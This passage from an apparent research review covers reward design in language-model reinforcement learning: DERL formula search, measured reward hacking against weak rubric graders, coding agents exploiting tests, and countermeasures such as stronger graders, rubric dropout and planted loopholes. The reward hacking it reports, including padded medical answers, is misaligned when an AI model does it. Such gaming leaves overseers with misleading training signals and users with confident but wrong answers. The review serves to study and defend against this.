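| Completing the task | 21.1% | 10.9% |
| Plain average of the ingredients | 37.9% | 18.0% |
| Hand-designed reward for each step | 46.9% | 26.5% |
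| DERL, one formula throughout | 47.7% | 30.1% |
| DERL, a new formula for each stage of training | 98.2% | 31.3% |

Changing the reward formula as the policy improved doubled the policy's success rate on familiar tasks but hardly helped with most new ones. It helped more on new types of household tasks, where the success rate rose from 65.0% to 76.4%.

DERL's lead over proposers that don't learn was small. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers gave an accuracy of 75.8%. The best formula from random search gave 76.5%, and formulas from GPT-4o, which saw the previous round's scores, gave 77.2%. DERL gave 79.2%.

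The proposer learns, in part, to avoid bad formulas. In one run on household tasks, three of the first eight formulas scored 0, including one that never gave a positive reward, even for success. By the fourth batch, every formula scored at least 0.82. That batch contained the same formula three times, with scores of 0.875, 0.893 and 0.879, so the search can't reliably distinguish formulas whose scores differ by only 0.02.

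The single-formula version of DERL needs 40 to 128 training runs for its search. Its outer loop also needs an automatic test of success, which is available for mathematics and simulated household tasks but not for medical advice.

### When the policy learns to satisfy the grader

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Noise tends to average out over many answers, but a bias towards long or confident answers remains, and training can raise the score by increasing the bias term alone.

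Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured reward hacking in policies trained on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit and counted how many of these credits a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

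With the weak grader, the share of new credits that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. Larger policies showed the same pattern under the weak grader.

The graders mostly made three kinds of mistakes. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or covered the right topic without making the required point. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same.

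The rubrics themselves were a second problem, which better grading didn't solve. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare a policy's answers from before and after it was trained with the stronger grader. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the medical rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 after training, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

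About 90% of the weight in these rubrics was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted material. Longer answers with more claims therefore tend to score higher, even if some of the claims are wrong. The study doesn't prove that this imbalance caused the decline. Each configuration was also trained only once, and the panel consists of models that may miss the same problems.

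Policies also exploit checker programs. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites work by Zhong and colleagues in which coding agents often exploited the tests when the task was impossible. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) studied realistic bugs in checkers for mathematics, code and calls to software tools. In controlled settings, optimisation produced behaviour that earned high rewards but was rarely correct.

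### What the countermeasures achieved

The simplest remedy is a stronger grader. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, it cut the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But stronger graders cost more, and every answer has to be graded during training.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps a cheap grader and removes a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is missing. The grader has to apply the same remaining criteria to all answers to the same prompt, or GRPO's comparison between them would be meaningless.

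To measure the effect of dropout, Yang and colleagues had a stronger model grade answers to separate benchmark questions. Without dropout, the trained model's score on the science questions peaked at 67.5% and then fell by 21.5 points, while its score from the weaker grader stayed high. When dropout removed half the criteria, the score fell by 16.4 points. Over the last third of training, the score averaged 57.4% with dropout and 50.4% without it. In medicine, the largest gain from dropout was 3 points.

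Dropout therefore slows the decline without stopping it. The science policy trained without dropout was better at its peak than the one trained with dropout was late in training, so stopping at the peak would have helped more than dropout did. The peak shows up in the stronger model's grades but not in the cheap grader's reward. The stronger model costs 20 times as much to use, though grading a sample every 20 steps is far cheaper than grading every answer.

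Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside grader. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten answers, and compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities are, the more the policy has learned the rubric's criteria. With the weak grader, this measure stopped improving midway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end.

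Other remedies are applied before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* recommends testing a checker on many unusual inputs and comparing its verdicts with those of a stricter version. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in rubrics and repairs them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) addresses detection by placing known loopholes in test environments, so that a program can record exactly when an agent uses one. This avoids relying on a fallible judge, but it can detect only the loopholes placed there.

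### Harder to test than a robot's reward

Eureka's search through 80 candidate rewards for a simulated robot took under 200 GPU hours, while DR Tulu's final reinforcement learning run took 27,000. Testing 80 sets of rubrics at DR Tulu's scale would take over two million GPU hours, so a search like Eureka's is practical only with smaller models or shorter runs, as in DERL.

Researchers therefore often judge a criterion by a measure that takes less compute than a training run, such as how well the criterion separates the current answers. But a criterion that favours padding also separates answers. Yang and colleagues tested an existing method that gives more weight to criteria with varied verdicts, and it did worse on their medical benchmark than leaving the weights unchanged (27.0% against 28.2%). DR Tulu also favours criteria with varied verdicts, but it keeps writing new criteria, including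 penalties for tricks the policy has started to use.

The grader can also be less independent of the policy for language models than in robotics. In robotics, the policy is usually a separate network that has learned only to move, and the simulator can measure force or speed directly. A language model's grader may have learned from much the same text as the policy. If the policy has learned a wrong drug dose, a grader built from the same model will probably accept it.

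Training can still improve a policy when its grader comes from the same model. Shao and colleagues repeated part of their experiment using the policy's own starting model to write the rubrics and do the grading. The average score rose from 53.9 to 58.3, compared with 59.6 when they used GPT models instead. Those averages can't show whether the policy kept the errors it shared with its grader.

An exact measure of the truth would settle such questions, and a few artificial tasks provide one. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses rules that a program can apply exactly to both a decision and the reasons for it, then trains models under seven deliberately damaged checkers. Even in this setting, rewarding only the final decision stopped being useful within a few steps because the reward had reached its maximum.

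For open-ended questions, the closest equivalent to a simulator's readings is information that the grader has and the policy lacks. Shao and colleagues tested the effect of such information by training from the same starting point with three kinds of fixed rubric. The average score was 54.8 with general criteria, 55.6 with criteria that a model wrote from memory, and 56.7 with criteria based on a web search.
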